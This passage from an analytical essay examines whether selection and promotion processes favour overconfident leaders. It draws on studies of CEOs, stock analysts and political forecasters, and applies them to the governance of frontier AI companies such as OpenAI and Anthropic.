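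Investors also have less reason than a safety regulator to mind overconfidence. A venture fund that backs 20 companies can lose only what it invested in each and may make a fortune on one, so it may benefit when an overconfident founder takes a long shot that a calibrated founder would decline. The fund does not bear the harm that a failure causes to people outside the company.

### How seven AI companies got their heads

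| Company | Head | Route to the post | Who can remove the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Co-founder, chief executive since 2019 | The board, whose members the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Co-founder | The board, on which a trust elects four of seven directors and the founders three |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 | The management of Google and its parent company, Alphabet |
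| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder | In practice only himself, because he holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Founder; his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in 2026 | In practice only himself, because he controls SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder | In practice only himself, because he is the main owner |
| Alibaba | Eddie Wu | Appointed in 2023 | The board, most of whose members a group of senior managers nominates |

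Six of the seven lead a company they founded or one that bought it, and the seventh, Wu, belonged to Alibaba's original team. The experiments on interviews are therefore less relevant to these people than the experiments on entering contests. Hassabis's appointment was the closest to a conventional promotion. Google had nine years of his work to judge when it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 and put him in charge of both. Meta also has an appointed head of AI below Zuckerberg. In 2025 it bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer.

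Earlier experiments suggest that people lose trust in an adviser whose specific claims turn out to be false. At Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, a head who lost trust this way would keep his job unless he agreed to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have boards that can dismiss their chief executives, and OpenAI's board has tried to do so.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave the public no examples. A non-profit controlled the company at the time, so the directors did not answer to shareholders, and formally nobody could overrule them.

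Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). An independent review later found that the board had dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

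The episode is weak evidence about whether Altman is overconfident, because the board's complaint was about candour, and a well-calibrated person can still withhold things from a board. It is better evidence of how hard it is to remove a successful founder. The directors had every formal power they needed, but not the support of employees or investors. This could be worrying, since staff with valuable shares are not neutral judges. It could also mean that the board was wrong, because the employees had watched Altman work far more closely than the directors had.

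In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all its directors. According to Stokel-Walker, many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, though the chair of its safety committee, Zico Kolter, does not. The new rules secure the Foundation's legal control, but the board already had legal control in 2023, and the directors would face the same pressure if the staff and investors again sided with the chief executive.

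### Anthropic's trust and its listing

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, set up a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors. In October 2026 its chair was Neil Shah, a global health specialist, and the other members were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. The trustees choose their successors, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

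loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, went through the board seat by seat shortly before the company sold shares to the public. Holders of common stock elected two directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred stock elected one, and the trust elected four. One of the trust's seats had been empty since May, however, so its directors were three out of six, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Until the trust filled the seat, it had no majority.

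Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, says that the trust will continue to elect a majority of the directors. But the seven co-founders receive a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, this would be the first time that the company's leaders had extra voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the co-founders' share to the arrangements that Zuckerberg and Musk use. Outside investors lose the most, because they used to elect a director of their own and can now be outvoted on all three seats.

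The trust could still have Amodei dismissed as chief executive if all four of its directors voted for it, but the founders have a way to resist. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that if the trust appoints someone to one particular seat of the four, or removes the holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and leave the decision to a vote of the employees. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If the employees backed the founders, the founders could keep that director in place against the trust's wishes, and that director and the founders' three would make a majority of four.

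Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023, while Anthropic's staff have a formal vote, but only on limited matters. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Nobody has yet tested any of this in a real dispute.

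### Optimists about AI

People also select themselves into the field of AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that people who expect fast progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, so experts' forecasts will tend to put human-level AI too early. The group compared forecasts published over several decades and found that the typical researcher working on artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human abilities, expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the typical researcher in the rest of the field. Other AI researchers expected it several decades sooner than people outside the field.

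AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could explain these gaps, because people who know more about AI may have good reasons to expect it sooner. The samples were also small. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 researchers on general intelligence, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 other people. These forecasts are older than today's large models, and the fast progress since then makes the expertise explanation more plausible.

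A leader can expect AI soon without expecting it to be safe. Anthropic's founders started their company because they thought the technology was both near and dangerous. If they are overconfident, it is more likely about their ability to handle the danger better than others, which would be overplacement. In its filing, Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Companies selling shares usually praise their leaders, though the claim may be true.

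No study has tested any of the seven heads for overconfidence, and their careers are weak evidence either way. Amodei and his colleagues left a leading laboratory to start a rival, and before its listing in 2026 Reuters reported that it was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion. People who overestimated their chances and got lucky could have had this success, but so could people who judged their abilities correctly.

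## How promotion by results rewards risk-takers

Many companies choose their senior managers through promotion contests, which economists call tournaments. People compete for a higher post on their results, because a confident manner can fool an interviewer but doesn't change last year's sales. But results depend on risk and luck as well as ability, and overconfident managers take more risk than they realise. A company that promotes whoever did best may therefore promote overconfident managers unusually often, even if its directors ignore how confident candidates seem.

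Of the seven heads of AI companies, only Hassabis and Wu rose through anything like promotion by results. The argument applies more directly to the managers below company heads. It also applies in part to founders, because investors tend to back whoever has done best so far.

### Goel and Thakor's model

In 2008 the economists Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor turned this idea into a mathematical model. Managers choose projects using information that the board cannot check, and the board promotes the manager with the best result to chief executive. The managers differ in ability and confidence, but the board observes neither.

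An overconfident manager in this model believes that her private information is more precise than it is, a form of overprecision. Suppose her research suggests that a new product will earn $10 million, and such research is typically wrong by $15 million in either direction. The chance of a loss is then about 25%, and a calibrated manager might choose something safer. The overconfident manager thinks her research is typically wrong by only $5 million, so she puts the chance of a loss at about 2% and goes ahead.

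An overconfident manager takes bigger gambles, so her results vary more. When many managers compete, the best result is likely to come from someone whose results vary a lot, so she has a better chance of promotion than an equally able colleague who judges risks correctly. A high result is still evidence of ability, so a board that wants to maximise the company's value should promote the manager with the best result. Overconfident managers can therefore have an advantage even if nobody bluffs and no director is impressed by confidence.

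Goel and Thakor also found that some overconfidence in a chief executive is good for shareholders. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each company to take any risk that pays on average. A chief executive has much of his wealth and his reputation tied up in one company and may turn down such risks. Moderate overconfidence makes these risks look smaller to him, which brings his choices closer to what shareholders want. A chief executive who is too overconfident accepts projects that lose money on average, and the company's value falls.

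Overconfident chief executives in the model also gather too little information. Suppose an executive's estimate is typically wrong by 4 points, and an independent test would be just as accurate. Combining the two would cut her average squared error from 16 to 8. If she believes she is typically wrong by only 2 points, she expects the test to cut that error from 4 to 3.2. That is a tenth of the improvement she would really get, so she may decide the test isn't worth the money. The head of an AI company who is too sure that an AI system is safe would likewise see little point in another month of testing, though Goel and Thakor did not study such decisions.

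Finally, the board dismisses chief executives whom it finds to be extremely overconfident or extremely diffident, but only after promoting them and learning more about them.

### An example with invented numbers

In this made-up example, whose numbers do not come from Goel and Thakor, a company has 1,000 managers, of whom 200 are overconfident. The overconfident managers' yearly results average −0.2 with a standard deviation of 2, while the other 800 managers' results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The overconfident managers do slightly worse on average, and their results are twice as spread out.

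Suppose the company regards anyone with a result above 2 as a star. About 13.6% of the overconfident managers (27 people) and about 2.3% of the others (18 people) reach that level. So 60% of the stars are overconfident, although only 20% of the managers are. Overconfident managers also make up about two thirds of those with results below −2.

| How the company chooses people | Share who are overconfident |
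|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Result above 2 in one year | 60% |
| Result above 3 in one year | 91% |
| Best average over four years (the same number of people) | 54% |
| Result above 2, after five years of dismissing anyone who falls below −2 | 38% |

Raising the threshold for promotion makes the problem worse, because almost nobody gets a result above 3 without taking large risks. Judging managers on a longer record helps little. Averaging four years reduces the influence of luck on everyone, but the overconfident managers' averages are still twice as spread out as their colleagues'. Dismissing people for bad results works better, since it removes about 18% of the overconfident managers each year and only 2% of the others. A company loses this protection if it forgives failures or lets managers blame them on the market.

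The example leaves out differences in ability. In it, the stars will do slightly worse next year (−0.12 on average) than a manager picked at random (−0.04). If some managers were much abler than others, the stars would probably be better than average, which is why the board in Goel and Thakor's model promotes them, but they would still include too many overconfident people.

### Extreme results as evidence of ability

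Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that people with the very best results can be less able, on average, than people who did merely very well. This happens when extreme results come mostly from situations where luck plays a large part. The same may be true of forecasters who correctly predict an extreme event.

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, applied similar reasoning to companies that compete to survive. Their simulation has 50 firms, each with a skill of either 1 or 0, with equal probability. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term drawn once, when it enters the market. In every period, the worst-performing 10% of firms leave and new ones replace them.

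If luck follows a bell curve, the share of skilled firms among the survivors keeps rising. If luck has a long tail, so that a few firms get extremely lucky, the share rises at first and then falls back towards one half. In that case, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

With bell-curve luck, a firm that scores 4 has a 97% chance of being skilled, because an unskilled firm almost never scores that high. With the long-tailed luck in the simulation, the chance is 71% for a firm that scores 2, 55% for one that scores 10, and barely above 50% for one that scores 100, because skill adds only one point while luck sometimes adds a hundred. Only firms with extreme scores survive for a long time, so long survival becomes weak evidence of skill.

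The result depends on each firm's luck persisting from one period to the next. When Denrell and colleagues gave every firm new luck in each period, skilled firms became more common even with the long-tailed distribution, because firms then had to pass many separate tests to survive. They also note that other researchers have found selection working against highly variable performers, as in the last row of the table.

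AI companies probably resemble the case of lasting luck more than that of fresh tests. A founder who bet early on large language models could use the first success to attract money, staff and computing power, which made the next success easier. Outsiders should therefore be cautious about treating a company's enormous value as proof of its founder's judgement, although even the luckiest firms in this simulation are slightly more likely than not to be skilled.

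### What executives do with their stock options

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, judged chief executives' confidence by how they used their stock options. An option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a set price, usually the share price on the day of the grant, and typically lasts ten years. If the shares rise, the executive can buy at the set price, sell at the higher one and keep the difference.

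Most investors gain by holding an option until it is about to expire. But a chief executive's salary, shares and career already depend on the company, and he cannot sell the options or legally insure himself against a fall in the share price. Once the share price has risen far enough, a cautious executive should exercise his options and put the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they had at least once held an option into its last year although the share price was at least 40% above the option's exercise price. In the typical case it was 253% above.

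The sample was 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Chief executives classed as overconfident made at least one acquisition in 108 of their combined 662 years (16%), and the others did so in 343 of 3,249 (11%). The odds of making an acquisition in a given year were therefore 65% higher for the overconfident group. Investors also reacted worse to this group's bids. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares lost 0.90% on average if the chief executive was overconfident and 0.12% if not.

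Other explanations for why executives keep their options fit the evidence less well. If they had good news that the market lacked, they should have profited from waiting, but they typically did worse than if they had sold and diversified. If they enjoyed risk, it would be hard to explain why they preferred to pay in cash and to buy companies in unrelated industries. Malmendier and Tate also found that business journalists more often described these executives as "confident" or "optimistic".

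Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, raise the possibility that executives who hold their options too long are simply less able. A less able executive might misjudge when to use an option, and also make poor acquisitions, without being overconfident. The researchers had assessments of more than 2,600 candidates for management posts by ghSMART, a consulting firm that interviews each candidate for about four hours. They found 67 who had become chief executives of public companies, nine of whom counted as overconfident on the option measure.

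The nine had lower marks for general ability, particularly for analytical skill, organisation, listening and openness to criticism. They also had lower marks for staying calm under pressure, whereas overconfident people in the laboratory videos seemed especially calm. Perhaps a trained interviewer can see past a calm manner in four hours, or the option measure picks out a different kind of person.

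After Kaplan and colleagues accounted for ability, the option measure still helped to explain how companies invested, so they conclude that it captures something distinct from low ability. This result is fragile because the group had only nine people. If part of the gap in merger results reflects ability, overconfidence harms those results less than Malmendier and Tate's figures suggest.

### Promotions and dismissals

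The most direct test of Goel and Thakor's prediction compares the managers whom companies promoted with those they passed over. In *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, Li and Tong studied 1,063 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1992 and 2010, treating 707 as retirements and 356 as dismissals. They classified executives by when they held or exercised their stock options. They counted executives as overconfident if they had at least twice held options when the share price was at least double the exercise price, as diffident if they had repeatedly exercised options for a gain of 30% or less, and as rational otherwise.

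By this measure, 35% of 4,596 chief executives were overconfident, compared with 23% of 24,434 senior managers. The table shows what happened when an overconfident chief executive left.

| Reason the overconfident chief executive left | Overconfident among the senior managers | Overconfident among successors from inside | Overconfident among successors from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 49.5% | 60.3% | 45.8% |
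| Dismissal | 43.4% | 39.8% | 18.4% |

After a chief executive retired, overconfident managers were about one and a half times as likely as their colleagues to get the job, as Goel and Thakor predicted. After a dismissal, this advantage disappeared, and boards that hired from outside mostly chose people classed as rational. Li and Tong take this as a sign that boards notice overconfidence when it has caused trouble and then select against it. They also found that companies' overinvestment fell significantly after an overconfident chief executive was dismissed but not after one retired, which fits this reading.

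Li and Tong attribute the promotions partly to the retiring chief executives, who may hire and recommend people who think as they do. A rise in the company's share price could be a simpler explanation for some of the pattern. An executive can count as overconfident only if the share price has doubled since an option was granted, and executives of the same company own options on the same shares. A boom would therefore make the old chief executive, the other managers and the successor all more likely to be labelled overconfident, even if none of them had influenced the others.

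This objection has less force against the comparison between promoted and passed-over managers, since they worked in the same companies. But the promoted managers may have had larger or older option grants, which would give them more chances to meet the test. A manager who expects to get the top job may also keep options to show loyalty. The gap between 49.5% and 60.3% is fair evidence for a modest bias in promotion, and the evidence would be stronger if another measure of overconfidence gave a similar result.

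Evidence on dismissals tends to support Goel and Thakor's prediction. Campbell, Gallmeyer and colleagues (2011), in *CEO optimism and forced turnover*, found that both very optimistic and very pessimistic chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs than moderately optimistic ones. Li and Tong found the same for overconfident chief executives, who were 41% of those dismissed but 35% of all chief executives. The difference for diffident chief executives could have been due to chance. Li and Tong defined dismissal roughly, counting any departure before the age of 59 unless the person had died or stayed on the board.

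Counts of formal dismissals probably understate how often chief executives lose their jobs because of poor results. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, estimate that 38% to 55% of departures would not have happened if the company had done well. Boards therefore do correct mistakes, but usually only after poor performance. That delay may be acceptable when the mistake is a bad acquisition, but it is much less acceptable when a single AI release could cause serious harm.

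Boards may also learn from past success which traits to look for in a chief executive. Campbell (2014), in *CEO optimism and the board's choice of successor*, found that boards were significantly more likely to choose a moderately optimistic successor if the departing chief executive had been moderately optimistic, especially if the board was independent or had a good reputation. A young AI company has had at most two or three chief executives, so its board has little such experience to learn from.

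### When a company should want overconfident people

Overconfident chief executives seem to be good at innovation. Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe found in 2011 that when an overconfident chief executive took over a large American company, its patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by roughly 25% to 35%. The link was stronger in more competitive industries. In 2012 David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found that companies with overconfident chief executives spent more on research and got more patents and citations for the same spending, but only in innovative industries.

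Li and Tong's figures suggest that research-heavy industries keep overconfident chief executives. In those industries, 45% of the chief executives who retired were overconfident, compared with 34% elsewhere. AI companies belong to a competitive, research-heavy industry, so their investors may be right to prefer somewhat overconfident leaders. But patents and citations measure what an innovation contributes but not the harm it does to others.

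An overconfident employee can also be useful for a different reason. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) models an employee who sees evidence he cannot pass on to his employer and decides on the employer's behalf. Let *θ* be the best decision for the employer and *y*(*θ*) the one the employee would prefer. Each side loses the square of the distance between the actual decision and its own ideal, and the conflict of interest is *y*(*θ*) − *θ*.

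A well-calibrated employee is best for the company if the evidence does not change the expected size of this conflict, as when the two sides want exactly the same thing. An overconfident employee is best if a calibrated one would react too weakly to evidence. Suppose a manager deciding how long to test a product before launch dislikes departing from the usual schedule so much that he makes only half the change he thinks the evidence justifies. When the evidence justifies four extra weeks, a calibrated manager adds two. A manager who thinks the evidence is twice as strong as it is believes it justifies eight, so he adds four.

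So overprecision can make a decision more cautious if the evidence points towards caution. If the employee reacts too strongly to evidence, the company should prefer someone underconfident. In an extreme case, it should ignore his private information and make the decision itself. Espitia also finds that the right pay scheme can reduce the employee's average bias, while his overconfidence keeps that bias from varying with the evidence.

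The model has two limitations that matter for frontier AI. First, the company in the model knows how confident each candidate is, but the Dutch recruiters in Ronay and colleagues' study could not tell. Second, the model's best decision is the one that is best for the company, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as the company cares about it.

### Does power make people overconfident?

Chief executives may be overconfident because companies select overconfident people, or because holding power makes them so. Boards should choose differently if selection is the cause, but if power is, even a carefully chosen, well-calibrated leader could become overconfident within a few years.

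In 2012, Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported five experiments on power and overconfidence. In some, participants remembered a time when they had held power over others, and in one the researchers assigned them to powerful or powerless roles. People who felt powerful were more overconfident and lost money because of it. The effect disappeared when the researchers made powerful people feel incompetent in their role, which suggests that it comes from feeling powerful and not from rank alone. The experiments produced only brief feelings of power, so they cannot show how ten years of running a company would affect a person's confidence.

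Two findings suggest that selection also plays a part. Li and Tong got similar results when they compared successors with other managers using only the years before the successors got the top job. Kaplan and colleagues mostly assessed candidates before they became chief executives, though about a third had already run a public company. Neither finding rules out an effect of power, since the managers in both studies already held senior posts.

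Ronay and colleagues found that candidates who already held a leadership post were hardly more overconfident than those who did not, which fits neither explanation well. A better test would measure overconfidence in a group of managers, including those who lose, before a promotion contest and again a few years later. If the winners were more overconfident from the start, the company selected for it. If they became more overconfident afterwards and the losers did not, power or success probably changed them.

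The two causes could also reinforce each other. A manager who wins promotion through a lucky gamble is likely to see the promotion as confirming her judgement, and she can take larger gambles in her new post.

### Stricter boards and lotteries

Companies can try to restrain overconfident leaders after choosing them. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts. At about the same time, the main American stock exchanges began requiring that most directors be independent of management. Goel and Thakor predicted that the act would give investors more precise information but reduce investment in projects.

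In 2015 Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda used these reforms as a natural experiment, comparing companies that had to change their boards with companies that already complied. In the companies that had to change, overconfident chief executives invested less, took fewer risks, paid higher dividends and made better acquisitions after the reforms, and the companies became more profitable and more valuable. These changes did not occur in companies that had an overconfident chief executive but already complied. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but this is probably the best evidence that supervision can limit the harm an overconfident leader does.

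Boards can supervise only if they have power over the leader. The NYSE and Nasdaq exempt a company from the rule that most directors must be independent if one person or group holds more than half of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta.

Another remedy is partly random selection, in which a panel draws up a shortlist on merit and a lottery picks the winner. The University of Basel chose some of its professors this way in the 18th century. In the invented company above, if a lottery chose among all managers with a result above 0, about 19% of the winners would be overconfident, compared with 60% of the stars. The share is lower because large gambles help a manager reach the very top but do little to get her into the top half.

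Joël Berger, Margit Osterloh and colleagues tested partly random selection of leaders in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Overconfident leaders who had won their position in a competition claimed more for themselves than overconfident leaders chosen by a partly random procedure. Leaders who know that luck decided the last step have less reason to think they deserve the post more than the others on the shortlist, so a lottery might weaken the effect of power as well as the bias in selection. In another experiment, members of the same team found that partly random selection made able women more willing to compete, which could improve the pool of candidates.

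A lottery also ignores information about the candidates. In the invented company this does no harm, because managers differ only in how much risk they take. In a real company the best candidate on a shortlist may be much better than the fifth, and a lottery would usually pick someone else. The method makes most sense when the differences between the finalists are mostly luck, which may be common at the top, where all the candidates have excellent records. Banerjee and colleagues studied real companies, whereas the evidence for lotteries comes mainly from laboratory studies in which students led small groups for about an hour. Nobody knows how employees or investors would treat a chief executive chosen by lottery.

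## Whether accurate forecasters get ahead

Whether well-calibrated people lose out is a separate question from whether overconfident people rise. Researchers have scored the forecasts of stock analysts and followed their careers. They have also scored political experts' forecasts, but they have only a rough idea of how prominent each expert was.

An accurate forecaster may lack power because employers choose someone who sounds more confident, because leaders hear her advice but don't follow it, or because she never applied for a powerful job. Better interviews or a lottery among finalists would help her only in the first case.

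### Tetlock's political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock sat on a committee that discussed Soviet intentions, and noticed that famous experts contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019) reports that he then collected 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 experts, who had more than 12 years' experience on average.

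Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely they thought each was. Tetlock scored their calibration and how well they distinguished things that happened from things that did not. The experts did barely better than someone who gave every outcome a one in three chance, though they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Long experience and forecasting in their own field made little difference.

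The experts were also too sure of themselves. Tetlock said in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. They took part anonymously, according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, so they could not impress anyone by exaggerating, and their overconfidence was probably sincere.

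Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to explain why some experts did better than others. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea, such as free markets or environmental collapse. Foxes combine many smaller ideas and are quicker to admit mistakes. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19%. If the evidence should have moved an estimate from 70% to 40%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 52% and a typical hedgehog at about 64%.

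In Tetlock's book, "foxes", who draw on many ideas, made better forecasts than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, but hedgehogs got more attention. Experts who tended to weigh arguments on both sides were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The link with prominence is modest. If we split the experts in half on both measures, about 59% of the more balanced half would be in the less prominent half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Tetlock thinks overconfident experts both attract journalists and seek attention.

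Journalists also seem to forgive large errors. In *The Problem with Punditry*, Tetlock describes "boomsters", who gave a probability of 65% to optimistic ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and "doomsters", who gave 70% to pessimistic ones that came true 12% of the time. Forecasters who gave those probabilities every time would have Brier scores of 0.38 and 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%. Tetlock writes that the media rarely penalized such people for being wrong.

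Tetlock's finding is good evidence that accurate experts are somewhat less famous. It is weak evidence about their careers, because Tetlock did not measure whether they were less likely to get jobs, promotions or official appointments. A television producer wants viewers to keep watching, and loses nothing if a guest's prediction of a coup turns out to be wrong ten years later. A ministry that hires the same expert has more reason to care whether the prediction is right.

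### What accuracy did for stock analysts

Stock analysts are a better test, because they publish forecasts under their own names and have a clear career ladder. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) followed about 12,000 of them at some 600 American brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They classed the ten houses with the most analysts named in an annual poll of investors as high-status. These houses paid substantially more. The study counted moving to one of them from another house as a step up, and the reverse as a step down.

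Hong and Kubik ranked the accuracy of each analyst's earnings forecasts against that of other analysts covering the same company, then averaged the rankings over three years. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was above the other analysts' average. The table shows how much each trait changed an analyst's chance of moving in a given year. The rows on optimism compare analysts of equal accuracy.

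| Analysts | Moving up | Moving down |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance per year | 2.7% | 7.8% |
| Most accurate tenth | +1.1 points | −2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Least accurate tenth | −1.4 points | +4.8 points |
| Most optimistic tenth | +2.5 points | −3.2 points |
| Least optimistic tenth | −0.3 points (could be chance) | +0.4 points (could be chance) |

The most accurate tenth of analysts were 41% more likely than average to move up in a given year, which contradicts the strong claim that organisations pass over good forecasters. But optimism helped more, raising the same chance by about 90%. If these chances stayed the same for five years, about 13% of average analysts would move up, compared with 18% of the most accurate and 24% of the most optimistic.

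Accuracy mattered less to analysts' careers when their employer had recently taken some of their companies public. Analysts in the least accurate tenth were about 6 percentage points more likely to move down if their employer had not recently taken any of their companies public, but only about 4 points more likely if it had done so for 5% of them. The penalty for inaccuracy also fell from 8.1 points in the years up to 1995 to 4.6 points during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Bad forecasts did less damage to analysts who already had a reputation. They added 5.2 points to the yearly risk of moving down for most analysts, but only 1.6 points for those whom investors had just voted the best in their industry.

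AI company staff who judge whether their employer's new model is safe are in a similar position to analysts who cover shares their employer is selling. If the parallel holds, being right would matter less to their careers than to those of outside assessors. But Hong and Kubik's evidence is about brokerage houses, and safety staff don't publish a comparable forecast for every model.

The analysts' optimism was not necessarily overconfidence either. Hong and Kubik give the example of Henry Blodget, who replaced a more sceptical analyst at Merrill Lynch and readily repeated internet companies' optimistic projections. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which Blodget had privately disparaged shares that he recommended in public. Ke and Yu (2006) found evidence that some analysts also shade their forecasts to please the companies they cover and so get better access to managers'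 private information, whether or not their employer has an investment bank. A calibrated analyst could therefore get ahead by publishing forecasts she didn't believe.

Hong and Kubik's accuracy score also doesn't measure calibration, because an analyst who forecasts earnings of $2 a share doesn't state how sure she is. She could be accurate on average and still be far too certain of each forecast.

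Other studies of analysts show that employers punish boldness. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. At equal accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts that differed from the consensus. That should weed out some overconfident beginners, but it also discourages beginners from disagreeing with the consensus when they have good reason to.

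Investors also seem to value predictable errors. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always five cents too low, and another's miss by three cents in either direction. The second is more accurate, but an investor who knows the first analyst's habit can add five cents and get the exact figure. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* reports that consistent analysts are less likely to be demoted and more likely to win the investors' vote, and that some deliberately forecast low to make their errors consistent. Analysts can therefore benefit from pessimistic bias as well as optimistic bias.

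### One spectacular success

Brokerage houses could judge an analyst on dozens of forecasts, whereas founders and executives often have one famous success. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new products become big hits. Test audiences love 16 of the hits, but they also love 98 of the other 980 products, so a product they love has a 16 in 114 chance, or 14%, of becoming a hit. A careful forecaster never predicts a hit, because even the most promising products probably won't become hits, and she is right 980 times out of 1,000. A rash forecaster overreacts to the audiences and predicts a hit all 114 times. He is right only 898 times, but he predicted 16 of the 20 hits and she predicted none, so anyone looking for the person who saw the hits coming will choose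 him.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this is a general problem. Judging forecasters only on extreme events is bound to make skilful ones look bad if those events are hard to predict.

Denrell and Fang tested their argument in two laboratory experiments and on economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the *Wall Street Journal*. Denrell (2013) writes in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the economist who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation, and credited a visit to a maker of $250 jeans that could not keep up with demand. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous surveys.

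Denrell also says that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all, which is stronger than the argument supports. The example depends on the audiences being poor judges. If they had loved the same 16 hits but only one of the other products, a careful forecaster would have predicted hits too, and a correct prediction would be good evidence of skill. We can't learn much from a correct prediction without knowing how predictable the event was.

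Bad forecasters can also make good investments. If a hit returns ten times the money and everything else returns nothing, putting $1 into each of the 114 products that audiences loved brings back $160. A rash forecaster who expected all of them to be hits profits, although he was wrong about 98. A calibrated investor would have bought the same products because a 14% chance of $10 is worth $1.40. Both would have made the same money and could say they had backed the winners early, so only a record of the probabilities they stated beforehand would tell them apart.

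Denrell and Fang showed who tends to make spectacular predictions, but they did not follow anyone's career. They treat it as well known that companies promote people for such predictions.

### The careers of proven forecasters

Until recently almost nobody had a long record of scored forecasts, so employers rarely had one to consider. That changed with the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and colleagues that won a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency (*Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). The project called its best 2% of forecasters superforecasters. In *Can You See the Future?*, Zweig (2015) found that they included a pharmacist, a Pilates instructor, a welfare caseworker and a Canadian underwater-hockey coach, alongside many mathematicians, scientists and software engineers.

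Governments didn't knowingly pass over these people, because nobody knew how well they could forecast until they volunteered. A pharmacist who forecasts well also wouldn't necessarily be good at running a ministry, since forecasting is only part of a leader's job. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) notes that the average superforecaster had an IQ just under 115, at about the 80th percentile, and most people at that level don't hold powerful posts.

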